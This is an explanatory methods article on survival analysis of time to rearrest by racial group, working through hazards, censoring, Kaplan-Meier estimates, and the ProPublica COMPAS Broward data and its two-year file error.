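# Comparing time to rearrest across racial groups with survival analysis

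## What is measured when rearrest is studied over time

Survival analysis is a set of statistical methods for studying the time until an event happens. The name comes from medicine, where the event is often a patient's death. Criminologists have mainly used these methods to study the time until recidivism, a return to offending as shown in official records (Chung, Schmidt and Witte, 1991, *Survival analysis*). The event they record is often a rearrest. Researchers can use the same methods to compare how the risk of rearrest differs between racial groups at each point after release, and so whether a gap opens in the first weeks or only later.

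Recidivism studies usually measure only whether police rearrest a person within a fixed period, often two years. In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 people, A and B, are released on the same day. In group A, police rearrest 300 people in the first six months and another 100 over the next eighteen. In group B, they rearrest 50 in the first six months and 350 over the next eighteen. The two-year rate is 40% in both groups, so a study with a yes/no outcome finds no difference. But a reentry program that starts six months after release would come too late for 300 of the 400 people rearrested in group A, compared with 50 of the 400 in group B. The result also depends on the cut-off, since a study that stopped at six months would report a rate of 30% for group A and 5% for group B.

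### Survival, hazard and cumulative hazard

T is the time from release to rearrest. The survival function, S(t) = P(T > t), is the share of a group not rearrested by time t. It starts at 1 and can only stay level or fall. For example, it might be 0.70 in group A and 0.95 in group B at six months, but 0.60 in both at two years.

The hazard, h(t), is the rate of rearrest at time t among those not yet rearrested. To define it, take the probability of a rearrest in a short interval after t, given none before t, divide by the length of the interval, and let the interval shrink:

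h(t) = lim P(t ≤ T < t + Δt | T ≥ t) / Δt, as Δt → 0

*Survival Analysis Part I*, a tutorial for medical researchers, summarizes the hazard as relating to the current event rate and survival as relating to the cumulative non-occurrence of the event. The hazard is a rate, so it is expressed per unit of time and can be larger than 1.

The cumulative hazard, H(t), is the hazard added up (integrated) from release to time t. It has a simple link to survival. The hazard equals the speed at which S(t) is falling, divided by S(t) itself, and that ratio is the derivative of −ln S(t). Since S(0) = 1, integrating gives H(t) = −ln S(t), or

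S(t) = exp(−H(t))

Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.30 a year. After two years, the cumulative hazard H is 0.60 and the share not yet rearrested, S, is exp(−0.60) = 0.55, so police have rearrested 45% of the group. The median time to rearrest, when S reaches one half, is ln 2 / 0.30 = 2.3 years. Out of 1,000 people, police rearrest 259 in the first year rather than 300, because the number still free and at risk shrinks during the year. In the second year they rearrest 192, again 26% of the 741 who were left, so the yearly count falls even though the risk to each person still free is unchanged.

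The same formula gives the average hazards in the two imagined groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested by 6 months | 30% | 5% |
| Rearrested by 24 months | 40% | 40% |
| Average hazard, months 0–6 (per year) | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| Average hazard, months 6–24 (per year) | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Cumulative hazard at 24 months | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The hazard ratio is one group's hazard divided by the other's. For group A relative to group B, it is about 7 in the first six months and about one third after that. The two-year percentages are equal only because these opposite differences happen to cancel by month 24.

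### Censoring and the risk set

Actual records are less uniform than the imagined groups, in which everyone leaves on the same day and the researcher follows all of them for two years. For example, police arrest Dana for a new offense five months after she leaves jail. Eli goes back to custody after eight months for missing appointments with his probation officer. This is a technical violation, which means a breach of probation or parole rules that is not itself a new crime. Frank is free and has no new arrest when the records stop, fourteen months after his release.

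Dana's time to rearrest is known. For Eli and Frank, the researcher knows only a minimum, more than eight months and more than fourteen. Statisticians call this censoring. A study that records only whether each person was rearrested within two years has no good way to classify either man. Dropping them gives a rearrest rate of 100%, and counting them as successes gives 33%, though nobody watched either of them in the community for two years.

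Survival methods use each person's data for as long as they are available. The risk set at a given time consists of the people still free, observed and not yet rearrested. At five months it includes all three people, so Dana's arrest counts as one out of three. At ten months it includes only Frank. The Kaplan-Meier curve, the standard estimate of S(t) from censored data, is calculated from such fractions. If the hazard is assumed to be constant, its estimate is one arrest in 27 person-months (5 + 8 + 14), or about 0.44 per person-year.

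This works if censored people would have faced the same hazard as similar people who stayed under observation. That is easy to accept for Frank, whose follow-up ended when the study period did. It is harder to accept for Eli, because someone who skips probation appointments may have been closer to a new arrest than the average person still free. For that reason, some analysts treat a return to custody as a competing event, one that prevents a rearrest from being the first event.

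Censored cases can outnumber observed rearrests. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (Han, Greenewald and Shah, 2025) follows 8,690 defendants from release in data from Broward County, Florida, and finds a rearrest for 2,410. The other 6,280, or 72%, were censored.

### Survival models in recidivism research

These methods reached criminology around 1970. Bierens and Carvalho (2007), in *Semi-Nonparametric Competing Risks Analysis of Recidivism*, name Partanen (1969), Carr-Hill and Carr-Hill (1972) and Stollmack and Harris (1974) as the pioneering studies. Stollmack and Harris, in *Failure-Rate Analysis Applied to Recidivism Data*, applied the failure-rate models that engineers use for machinery to a correctional release program in Washington, D.C. A conventional comparison of the proportions who failed showed no significant difference between program participants and controls, but the failure-rate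 model showed a significant difference for the same people. A later paper, *A Note on the Nonparametric Analysis of the Stollmack-Harris Recidivism Data*, used methods from medical trials that need no assumption about the shape of the hazard.

Machinery is an awkward model for people, though. Every component wears out, and a constant hazard likewise implies that everyone released will eventually fail. In 1977, Maltz and McCleary proposed an alternative in which some people never return to crime and the rest fail at a constant rate. *Parameterization of Recidivism* (1981) describes and modifies their model. Maltz's 1984 book, *Recidivism*, gave as much room to defining the event as to the statistics because, he argued, a faulty definition can lead to bad policy however good the model. *Failure Rate Regression Model for the Study of Recidivism* (Barton and Turnbull, 1981) had already introduced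 versions of Cox regression, which estimates hazard ratios while adjusting for other characteristics.

The economists Peter Schmidt and Ann Dryden Witte went furthest in developing the idea of a group that never returns. In *Predicting Criminal Recidivism Using "Split Population" Survival Time Models* (1987), they studied people who left North Carolina prisons between July 1977 and June 1978, with 70 to 81 months of follow-up. The event they measured was a return to prison in the state. The hazard rose at first and then fell very quickly, and none of the five standard distributions they tried could reproduce that pattern. The constant-hazard model implied that 94% would be back within 25 years. In their best "split" model, which estimates the share who ever return separately, that share was 45%. The split model also accounts for much of the fall in the hazard, because as people return to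 prison, those who never will make up a growing share of the risk set.

Schmidt and Witte modeled how each characteristic affected the chance of ever returning and, separately, the time to return among those who did. Race had a statistically significant effect on the chance of returning but not on the timing. In a proportional hazards model of the same data, a form of Cox regression, people whom the records did not list as Black had a hazard about 36% lower. A hazard ratio alone therefore does not show whether more people in one group return or the same number return sooner. However, Schmidt and Witte discarded about half of their records because information was missing, fitted the models to 1,540 people, and could not separate delays in offending from delays in the courts.

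In Western Australia, by contrast, Aboriginal and non-Aboriginal men differed both in how many returned to prison and in how fast. Broadhurst, Maller and colleagues (1988), in *Aboriginal and Nonaboriginal Recidivism in Western Australia*, followed all 11,262 people released for the first time from the state's prisons between July 1975 and June 1984. They estimated that 80% of Aboriginal men would eventually return, against 48% of non-Aboriginal men, with median times to return of 11 and 18 months. The medians can only describe the men who return, since fewer than half of the non-Aboriginal men were expected to do so.

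Distinguishing people who will never be rearrested from those who have not been rearrested yet requires long follow-up. Bierens and Carvalho left this distinction out of their model because about 60 months of data were too few to support it. The Broward records cover at most 39 months, so they can show when a gap between racial groups appears within that time but are little help in estimating the share of people who would never be rearrested.

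Chung and colleagues surveyed this work in 1991, using North Carolina releases as their worked example. Rodríguez still uses those data in *Weibull and Log-Normal Models* to teach survival analysis at Princeton. Criminologists also still use the approach. *Time-Varying Recidivism Risk Following Release from Long-Term Incarceration* (2026), for example, examines the timing of rearrest among 5,456 people who had served at least ten years in Illinois prisons.

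### COMPAS and the Broward County records

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a risk score sold by the company Northpointe. It is based on answers to 137 questions, which defendants provide or staff fill in from criminal records. In 2016, the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica reported that Northpointe would not disclose how it calculates the score. Broward County used the score mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The recidivism score is given in deciles from 1 to 10, with 10 the highest risk. Scores of 1 to 4 are labeled "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".

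Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the score as a prediction of a new misdemeanor or felony offense within two years. A score could predict this yes/no outcome perfectly and still put people with quite different timing in the same band, just as groups A and B have the same two-year rate despite their different timing.

ProPublica published its Broward data in 2016 with *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Through a public records request, it obtained the COMPAS scores of all 18,610 people the county scored in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 scored before trial. Its reporters collected court and jail records up to April 2016 and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. They found matching errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. The data use the sheriff's office's racial classifications. A person counted as a recidivist after a new offense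 that led to a jail booking, but most traffic matters and arrests for missing a court date did not count.

The dispute that followed was about two-year outcomes. ProPublica found that among defendants with no new offense within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Defenders of the score replied that defendants with the same rating had similar rearrest rates whatever their race. Chouldechova showed in 2016 that when overall rearrest rates differ between groups, an imperfect score cannot in general have both equal error rates and equal rearrest rates at each rating. To calculate its error rates, ProPublica had to drop everyone with less than two years of records, which left 7,214 people, while its survival model used 10,314. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) identified a data-processing mistake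 in the two-year files, so figures from them should be used with care.

### Disparity and bias

A disparity is any measured difference between groups, whatever its cause. Bias is unequal treatment or systematic error by an identifiable person, institution or score. Researchers were already making this distinction before the Broward dispute. In a study of about 34,000 federal offenders, cited by ProPublica, Skeem and Lowenkamp found that Black offenders had higher average risk scores than white offenders, but concluded that bias did not explain this disparity.

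Survival curves measure disparities in rearrest between groups. In the cohort that Han and colleagues built from the Broward files, 23% of the Black defendants whom COMPAS rated low risk were rearrested during follow-up, compared with 17% of the white defendants with the same rating. Differences in offending, policing, supervision or the make-up of the groups could explain a gap like this, or a gap in the timing of rearrest.

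People in one group may commit new offenses sooner. Han and colleagues suggest unequal access to stable housing, work and social services after release as a plausible reason, and such a difference could build up over months.

Differences in policing can produce different rearrest curves for two groups that offend at the same rate. Suppose people in both groups commit 1.5 offenses a year, but an offense leads to arrest 20% of the time in one group and 30% in the other. The hazards of rearrest are then 0.30 and 0.45 a year, and 45% of the first group and 59% of the second are rearrested within two years.

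Supervision can hasten or prevent rearrest. A parole officer who checks on people often may discover new offenses early, which shortens the time to rearrest. The same officer may also send people back to custody for technical violations, which removes them from the risk set before they can be rearrested.

Age and criminal history predict rearrest, so differences in them between racial groups affect the comparison. In the North Carolina data, younger people and people with more previous incarcerations returned to prison sooner. A group with more of these people will have a higher hazard even if race makes no difference among people of the same age and record. Researchers can adjust for characteristics recorded in the files, which in the Broward data include age, charges and prior offenses, but not income or the support a person had after release.

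## Choosing the event, the starting date and the follow-up

A measure of recidivism needs a starting event, a later event that counts as failure, and a follow-up period. *2018 Update on Prisoner Recidivism* (Alper, Durose and Markman, 2018) sets out these requirements for the US Bureau of Justice Statistics. Researchers often choose all three according to what the available records allow. Any of these choices can create or hide a gap between racial groups, and a statistical model fitted later may not correct the distortion.

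### Arrest, conviction or return to prison

No single event is the standard measure of recidivism. Police track rearrests, probation offices track revocations and prison administrators track readmissions (John Jay REC, 2026). All of these are actions by officials and do not necessarily reflect what the person did, a limitation that *The Limits of Recidivism* (National Academies, 2022) emphasizes.

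The Bureau's study of people released from state prisons in 2008 makes it possible to compare two events over the same ten years:

| Event within ten years | White | Black | Difference | Ratio of cumulative hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any arrest | 80.2% | 85.6% | 5.4 points | 1.20 |
| Arrest leading to conviction | 67.9% | 72.7% | 4.8 points | 1.14 |

The last column converts the percentages to cumulative hazards (H = −ln S) and divides the Black figure by the white one. Using conviction instead of arrest as the event narrows the gap only slightly. In both groups, the share with a conviction is about 85% of the share with an arrest. The conviction figures cover only 22 of the study's 24 states, so even this small drop may come from the two missing states. These results don't rule out unequal policing, because a conviction nearly always starts with an arrest.

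A researcher who uses convictions must also decide how to date them. Dating them by the verdict adds the time the court took to the time to recidivism. Suppose police rearrest people in two groups equally soon, but cases against one group take four months longer. That group's survival curve will fall four months later, and its members will seem to have gone longer without reoffending. Using the date of the arrest that led to the conviction avoids this problem. Follow-up must then end early enough for the courts to decide the last cases before the data are collected, or recent arrests that later lead to convictions will be missing.

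Returns to prison depend even more on official policy. *Event- and Offender-Based Recidivism Methodology Using the National Corrections Reporting Program* (Rhodes, Gaes and colleagues, 2019) counts any return of more than 30 days, including returns for technical violations. In a quarter of the 16 states studied, fewer than 11% of the people released in 2000 were back within a year, while in another quarter more than 28% were. Some states supervise everyone after prison and readily send people back, while others supervise few people and seldom send them back. States also differ in which sentences people serve in prison rather than a county jail, and these data omit returns to jail. If one racial group is concentrated in states that readily revoke parole, a comparison that pools the states will partly measure that policy.

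The term "arrest" needs a definition. In a 2009 validation study, Northpointe counted arrests that involved fingerprinting and a criminal charge. ProPublica took this to mean a jail booking, and excluded charges for crimes committed before the defendant's COMPAS screening. Without that exclusion, someone arrested a week after release for an older crime would count as having reoffended within a week. A group with more such arrests would have a higher hazard in the first weeks, where a study of timing might look for a gap.

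### Starting the clock and counting only time free

A study can measure time to rearrest from release, a risk assessment or sentencing. The sentencing date works well for people on probation, who usually remain in the community, but it can be up to three years too early for someone sentenced to three years in prison.

ProPublica measured time to rearrest from the day of the COMPAS screening. Barenstein found that 69% of defendants were screened on the day they went to jail or the day after. Many were therefore still in jail when follow-up began. People in jail cannot be arrested on the street, so the analysis has to exclude them from the risk set while they are in custody.

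Counting detention as time free can make groups with the same risk of rearrest look different. In a hypothetical example, two groups have the same hazard of rearrest when free, 0.30 a year, but after screening one group spends a month in jail and the other spends six months. If the researcher counts detention as time free, 24% of the first group and 14% of the second are rearrested within a year of screening. At two years the figures are 44% and 36%. The second group looks safer only because it spent longer in jail and so had less time free in which to be rearrested.

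The same mistake can hide a real difference. If the group detained longer had a hazard of 0.55 while free, nearly twice the other group's, the share rearrested after one year would still appear to be 24% in both groups.

ProPublica's survival model counted days from the screening and correctly removed people from the risk set while they were incarcerated. One person could contribute several spells of freedom, so the model had 13,344 observations for 10,314 defendants. Barenstein found 63 people in the full file whose time outside prison included an impossible negative spell. Barenstein also estimated that fewer than 2% of recidivists had committed the new offense while still in custody for the old one.

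The alternative is to start each person's clock at release, as Han and colleagues did with the same county's records. Seven months after screening, ProPublica's method may compare someone who has been free for six months with someone who left jail a month ago. If the risk of rearrest is highest just after release, the second person will have a higher hazard for that reason alone. Starting at release compares them after the same amount of time in the community, which suits a question about the first weeks after release. They still differ because the person detained longer has had more time to lose a job or an apartment.

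### Follow-up and the mistake in the two-year file

The length of follow-up determines which gaps a study can find. Among people released in 2005, Alper and colleagues report a seven-point gap in rearrest rates between Hispanic and white prisoners after one year, which had almost disappeared after nine years. A study also has to apply the same follow-up requirement to people who are rearrested and people who are not, but ProPublica did not do this in its two-year file.

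ProPublica's court records ended on April 1, 2016, so anyone screened after April 1, 2014 had less than two years of follow-up and should have been left out of a two-year file. But ProPublica kept anyone who had either been observed for two years or been rearrested within two years. For example, a person screened in September 2014 and arrested again that December stays in the file, while a person screened the same month who has no new arrest by the time the records end, nineteen months later, is dropped.

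Barenstein found the mistake by plotting how many people entered the file each week. The file contained 998 people screened after the cut-off, all of them recidivists. Removing them reduces the file from 7,214 people to 6,216, and the number rearrested within two years from 3,251 to 2,253. The two-year rearrest rate falls from 45.1% to 36.2%.

The correction affects some of the statistics in the COMPAS dispute much more than others. The positive predictive value is the share of people rated medium or high risk whom police rearrested, and the negative predictive value is the share of people rated low risk whom police did not rearrest. The false positive rate is the share of people with no rearrest who were rated medium or high risk.

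| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year rearrest rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| Negative predictive value | 65% | 73% | 71% | 78% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |

The false positive rates cannot change, because they depend only on people with no rearrest, and the correction removes none of those. The false negative rate, the share of rearrested people who were rated low risk, could have changed but only fell from 37.4% to 37.3% for all defendants together, because the 998 had almost the same mix of scores as the other recidivists. ProPublica's best-known finding, the racial difference in error rates, therefore still holds after the correction.

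The racial gap in rearrest also remains after the correction. The difference changes little, from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points, but the ratio grows. The rate for Black defendants was 31% higher than the rate for white defendants in the original file and is 42% higher in the corrected one. The error had added about nine percentage points to both groups' rates, which barely changed the difference between them but brought their ratio closer to 1.

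April 1, 2014 is still a slightly late cut-off, because ProPublica required two years outside custody from people with no rearrest. Someone screened in February 2014 who then spent three months in jail could not meet that requirement, but would have stayed in the file if rearrested. If one racial group spends longer in jail, this rule removes more of its members who were not rearrested. Barenstein tried an earlier cut-off of January 15, 2014, and got an overall rate of 36.3%, so the change barely affects the total. That test did not report rates separately by race.

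Survival analysis needs no such rule, because it treats people with short follow-up as censored.

### Whose releases the study follows

Most studies follow everyone released in a particular year. If the aim is to describe everyone who has ever been in prison, such a cohort includes too many people who return often. Rhodes (2014), in *American prisons are not a revolving door*, compares the problem to interviewing shoppers at a mall, where people who go every week are much more likely to be there on the day of the survey than people who go once a year.

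Over 15 years, a person released five times has about a 5 in 15 chance of appearing in any one year's cohort, compared with about 1 in 15 for a person released once. To correct for this, Rhodes and colleagues gave each person in the 2000 cohort a weight inversely proportional to their number of releases. The weights lowered the estimated share who returned to prison within 14 years from 57% to 35%. The estimates differ because yearly cohorts underrepresent people who never return. In Georgia, 54% of the 49,888 people born from 1965 to 1970 who had ever left a state prison never went back, but such people made up only 26% of the yearly cohorts released from 2000 to 2005.

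Both figures are correct. A parole office planning for the people about to leave prison needs the unweighted one, because it will supervise those people. Debates about the lasting consequences of a criminal record concern a much wider population, so RAND's *How Different Sampling Methods Paint Vastly Different Pictures of Recidivism* criticizes the use of cohort statistics in them.

Weighting a survival curve takes care. In a made-up example with 23 people, Rhodes and colleagues calculate that 28% without weights, and 56% with weights, had not returned by the last event. But their weighted risk set starts at 23 although the weights add up to only 20.15, and it still includes people whose observation has ended. Correcting both errors lowers the weighted figure to about 35%, so most of the apparent effect of weighting in this example comes from arithmetic errors. The results for the 2000 cohort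 do not depend on this calculation, because the records covered all 14 years and Rhodes and colleagues could count returns directly.

The choice of cohort can also change a racial gap. Suppose 30% of one group and 20% of another are frequent returners, who leave prison five times as often as everyone else. In a one-year release cohort, they make up 68% of the first group and 56% of the second. The difference grows from 10 percentage points to almost 13, while the ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.2.

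The Broward data have a version of this problem, because people with frequent arrests were more likely to be screened in 2013 or 2014. Barenstein found 688 people with more than one screening date. ProPublica kept one date for each, and it is unclear how it chose. Someone screened twice has usually been arrested twice. The second arrest may count as recidivism if follow-up starts at the first screening, but not if it starts at the second, because that arrest is then the starting point.

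### Errors and gaps in the records

In ProPublica's matching of scores to court records, a false match can give a person somebody else's arrest, and a missed match can hide a rearrest. These errors usually make a difference between groups look smaller if they are equally common in both. They can create a false difference if they are more common in one group, for example because more of its members share common names. ProPublica also dropped 719 people because it could not find the case behind their score, and left the last 756 identification numbers out of the two-year files without giving a reason.

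Geography is probably a bigger source of missing arrests. ProPublica took its criminal records from the Broward County clerk, so a defendant who moved away and was arrested elsewhere could appear to have no new arrest. Alper and colleagues used FBI and state records, which include out-of-state arrests that a local search would miss. Within three years of release, 7.7% of prisoners had been arrested outside the state that released them, and within nine years 15.4% had, though some were also arrested inside it. For people released in 2012, the figure was 11% within five years, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 34 States in 2012* (2021).

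These losses grow with time. Of the people arrested in their first year after release, 8% had an arrest outside the state, compared with 14% of those arrested in their ninth year. A study that relies on local records will therefore underestimate the later hazard more than the early one. If one racial group moves away more often, its curve will flatten too soon, and the gap between groups may seem to open or close months after release only because the records miss more of that group's arrests.

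The race listed in a criminal record is often somebody else's judgment. Finlay, Luh and Mueller-Smith (2024), in *Race and Ethnicity (Mis)measurement in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, linked court and prison records to Census Bureau data in which race was mostly self-reported or reported by a relative. The recorded race differed between the two sources for 17% of defendants and 10% of prison inmates. Race in court records often comes from the arresting officer's incident report, while prisons are more likely to ask people their race when they arrive.

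Most of the disagreements involved people recorded in the Census data as Hispanic, Asian, Pacific Islander or Native American. Agencies usually recorded Black and white people correctly, which makes a Black–white comparison safer than a Hispanic–white one. But recording Hispanic people as white also changes the white curve. If police rearrest 40% of white people and 50% of Hispanic people, and one in five people recorded as white is Hispanic, the recorded white rate will be 42% and the ten-point gap will shrink to eight. The prison systems in Minnesota, Missouri, Montana, Ohio and Vermont supplied no data on ethnicity, so Hispanic prisoners there cannot be compared with other groups.

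Each person's racial label should come from a record made at the start of follow-up. If a researcher uses the most recent record instead, people with new arrests will have had more chances to be relabeled, so the outcome influences who belongs to which group.

### Checking a methods section

The National Academies recommend that researchers specify which official actions they count and explain the limits of their records. A reader can check for both, and for the date used for the event, the day follow-up begins and how the study treats time in custody. Average days in custody by racial group are especially useful, because a reader can use them to judge whether an error in handling detention could explain the result. The paper should also say who recorded race and whether the search for new arrests covered a county, a state or the whole country.

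Readers can use published counts to find problems that are not described in the text. ProPublica's full file had 6,858 people with no new arrest and 3,473 with one. The two-year file had 3,743 and 3,471. It therefore left out 3,115 people without a rearrest but only two with one, a difference that would be very unlikely if the same rule had been applied to both groups.

Another test is to calculate the rearrest rate by starting date. In the two-year file, the rate was between 35% and 38% for every quarter up to March 2014. It was 99% for the next quarter and 100% for the two after that.

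Where the full data are available, a reader can also compare the fixed-period rate with a Kaplan-Meier estimate at the same date. Barenstein estimated from the full Broward file that 34.2% of people were rearrested within two years, which is far below the 45.1% in the faulty file and close to the corrected 36.2%. Running the same comparison for each racial group would show whether the selection affected some groups more than others.

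## Drawing the curves and measuring the gap between groups

A comparison of two groups usually starts with a graph showing a Kaplan-Meier curve for each. Calculating the curves requires only multiplication and division. Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the method in 1958, after a journal editor persuaded them to combine two similar manuscripts.

### A Kaplan-Meier curve for ten people

The curve drops only at times when police rearrest somebody. At each such time tᵢ, let nᵢ be the number of people in the risk set and dᵢ the number rearrested. The share who get past that time without an arrest is 1 − dᵢ/nᵢ, and the estimate of S(t) multiplies these shares together:

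S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), over all rearrest times tᵢ up to t

Suppose ten people leave jail. Police rearrest one of them in month 2, two in month 5 and one in month 9. Two others disappear from the records without a rearrest, one at month 4 and one at month 7. The last four are still free when the study ends at month 12.

| Month | Risk set | Rearrested | Share getting past this month | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
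| 2 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 8 | 2 | 6/8 | 0.675 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.54 |

The risk set falls from ten to eight between months 2 and 5 because one person has been rearrested and another has disappeared from the records. After a year, an estimated 46% have been rearrested and 54% have not. Ignoring the censoring gives 4 out of 10, or 40%, which assumes that neither missing person was rearrested by month 12. Dropping those two people gives 4 out of 8, or 50%, but discards a combined eleven months in which they are known not to have been rearrested.

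Estimating what probably happened to the missing people also gives 46%. Among those still under observation after month 4, the chance of a rearrest by month 12 was 1 − (6/8 × 4/5), or 40%. After month 7 it was 20%. Adding 0.4 and 0.2 to the four observed rearrests gives 4.6 out of 10. The method therefore treats each missing person as having the same chance of rearrest as the people who remained under observation. If these two were unusual, the true figure could be as low as 40%, if neither was rearrested, or as high as 60%, if both were.

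*Survival Analysis Part I* points out that with no censoring, the Kaplan-Meier estimate is the number of people without an event divided by the number who started. So if a study follows everyone for the full period, its published percentages are already points on a Kaplan-Meier curve.

### Confidence bands and the end of the curve

An estimate from ten people is very uncertain. The usual 95% confidence interval relies on Greenwood's formula for the standard error, which *Using Quadratic Programming to Reconstruct Data* gives in this form:

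S(t) × (1 ± 1.96 × √Σ dᵢ/(nᵢ(nᵢ − dᵢ)))

At month 12 the sum is 1/90 + 2/48 + 1/20 = 0.103, and the interval runs from 0.20 to 0.88. With a thousand people and the same proportions, the interval would run from 0.51 to 0.57. In small samples, the simple formula can also give limits that are impossible for a share, such as the upper limit of 1.09 at month 2. Many programs therefore calculate the interval on a transformed scale that keeps it between 0 and 1.

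The shaded band on many survival graphs is made by joining the 95% confidence intervals for each time. Each interval has 95% coverage only at its own time, so the chance that the true curve leaves the band somewhere is higher than 5%. Two groups can differ even when their bands overlap, so checking for a difference requires a significance test.

The right-hand end of a curve is based on the fewest people. In the sum above, the single arrest at month 9 contributes more uncertainty than the two at month 5, because only five people were left. Suppose the study had kept following one of the last four people and lost the other three at month 12. If police arrested that person in month 14, the curve would fall from 0.54 to zero, which would seem to show that everybody is eventually rearrested. Steps get larger late in follow-up because fewer people remain, as *Proposals on Kaplan–Meier plots in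 medical research* notes. A long flat stretch at the end can be just as misleading, since it may only mean that hardly anyone was left to be arrested.

A table under the graph showing how many people are still at risk lets readers see where the curves start to rest on too few people. *Practical guidance for collecting reproducible time-to-event endpoints in retrospective observational oncology studies* suggests ending the graph once any group has fewer than five people at risk. That is a very small number for comparing racial groups, where the gap of interest may be five percentage points. Whatever the threshold, the comparison should stop when the smaller group falls below it, even if the larger group still has plenty of people under observation.

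The vertical axis should start at zero, because starting it at 50% makes a small gap look large. When few people have had the event, *Survival Analysis Part I* recommends plotting 1 − S(t), the share who have had it, as a curve that starts at zero and rises.

### White and Black prisoners released in 2008

The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 24 States in 2008* (2021) reports arrest rates at several times after release, which can be read as points on two curves:

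| Years since release | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, arrested | 39.6% | 54.8% | 72.3% | 80.2% |
| Black, arrested | 45.2% | 61.4% | 78.6% | 85.6% |
| Difference in points | 5.6 | 6.6 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| Ratio of shares arrested | 1.14 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.07 |
| Ratio of shares never arrested | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Both ratios divide the Black figure by the white one. In the table, when the gap emerges depends on how it is measured. In percentage points, it opens in the first year and then stays between five and seven. By the ratio of those arrested, it is widest in the first year and shrinks after that. But the ratio of those not yet arrested moves further from 1 at every step, so by that measure the gap is still growing in the second half of the decade.

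The arithmetic in all of these accounts is correct. The ratio of those arrested has a ceiling, because a group cannot have more than 100% arrested. By year 10, 80.2% of the white group had been arrested, so the ratio could not exceed 1.25 even if police had arrested every Black person in the cohort. In year 1 the limit was 2.5. The ratio of those never arrested has no such ceiling, and small differences change it a lot once few people are left. At ten years it compares 14.4% with 19.8%.

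Health researchers have argued about the same problem. *Race and Mortality Revisited* describes how, as an outcome becomes more or less common, the relative gaps in that outcome and in its opposite tend to change in opposite directions. It criticizes the US National Center for Health Statistics for dealing with this by choosing one of the two gaps, since whatever makes the rates of a bad outcome differ also makes the rates of the good one differ. The criticism also applies to recidivism, where a report that the racial gap in rearrest "narrows over time" and a report that the gap in staying free of arrest "widens over time" could describe the same prisoners.

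Differences and ratios can also move in opposite directions. *Measuring health disparities* simulated random increases in disease in two populations and found that the absolute and relative gaps moved in the same direction 97% of the time when the rates started at 20% and 19%, but only half the time when they started at 20% and 0.1%. The finding for close rates doesn't apply well to arrest curves, because cumulative arrests don't rise at random and both groups are heading toward the same ceiling. The federal rates are fairly close, yet between the first and second years the difference grew while the ratio shrank.

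### The yearly hazards behind the table

The cumulative figures mix early arrests with late ones. To separate them, we can calculate the average hazard in each interval, which is the increase in the cumulative hazard, H = −ln S, divided by the interval's length in years. For white prisoners in the second year, H rises from −ln 0.604 = 0.504 to −ln 0.452 = 0.794, an average hazard of 0.290 a year. For Black prisoners it rises from 0.601 to 0.952, or 0.350 a year.

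| Average hazard per year | Year 1 | Year 2 | Years 3–5 | Years 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.504 | 0.290 | 0.163 | 0.067 |
| Black | 0.601 | 0.350 | 0.197 | 0.079 |
| Hazard ratio | 1.19 | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

Both hazards fall by more than 85% over the decade, but the ratio between them barely changes. Among people who have not yet been rearrested, Black people's rate of rearrest is about 20% higher both in the first year and in years six to ten.

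If the hazard ratio is 1.2 throughout, the share of Black prisoners not yet arrested equals the white share raised to the power 1.2. Applying this to the white column predicts that 45.4%, 61.4%, 78.6% and 85.7% of Black prisoners would have an arrest by years 1, 2, 5 and 10. The actual figures are within 0.2 points of these. A constant hazard ratio therefore accounts for all three patterns in the earlier table. The Black-to-white ratio of the shares arrested starts near 1.2 and moves toward 1, the ratio of the shares not yet arrested keeps falling, and the difference in percentage points rises to a peak of 6.7 during the third year, when about 60% of white prisoners have had an arrest, and then declines. No change in policing or behavior after release is needed to explain these patterns.

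With only four time points, however, a yearly average could hide a ratio of 1.5 in the first month and 1.1 later in the year. The Bureau's study of the previous cohort, *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 30 States in 2005* by Durose, Cooper and Snyder, gives a little more detail. Black prisoners had higher arrest rates than white prisoners from at least six months after release, but this still leaves the first weeks unexamined. The study also suggests that a lot happens within the first year, since about 28% of all the prisoners had an arrest in the first six months, and their average hazard fell from 0.66 a year in that half-year to 0.48 in the next.

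The hazard ratio isn't always constant either. In the 2005 cohort, 39.7% of white prisoners and 45.8% of Black prisoners were arrested within a year of release. Within five years, 73.1% and 80.8% had been. These figures give a Black-to-white hazard ratio of 1.21 in the first year and 1.29 over the next four. The two cohorts come from different sets of states, so the difference in pattern may have nothing to do with the three years between them.

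The yearly percentages that the Bureau of Justice Statistics highlights for the 2008 cohort, which fall from 43% in the first year to 22% in the tenth, count everyone arrested during the year, including people already arrested since their release. The hazard in the table counts only first arrests after release, and it is 7% to 8% a year in the last five years. Someone who has gone five years without an arrest therefore has much less than a 22% chance of being arrested in the following year.

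### Median and restricted mean time

The gap can also be expressed in months, as the difference between the groups' median times to rearrest. The median is the time when S(t) falls to one half, and both groups in the 2008 cohort reach it during the second year. If the hazard is constant within that year, the medians are about 20 months for white prisoners and 15 months for Black prisoners. The hazard probably falls during the year, which would make both medians slightly earlier.

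The median is easy to explain, but it depends on a single point of each curve and does not exist if fewer than half the group are rearrested during follow-up. The ten-person curve never falls below 0.54, and in the full Broward file only about a third of defendants were rearrested within two years. An ordinary mean is even less useful, because it requires knowing when the last person will be rearrested, and some people never are.

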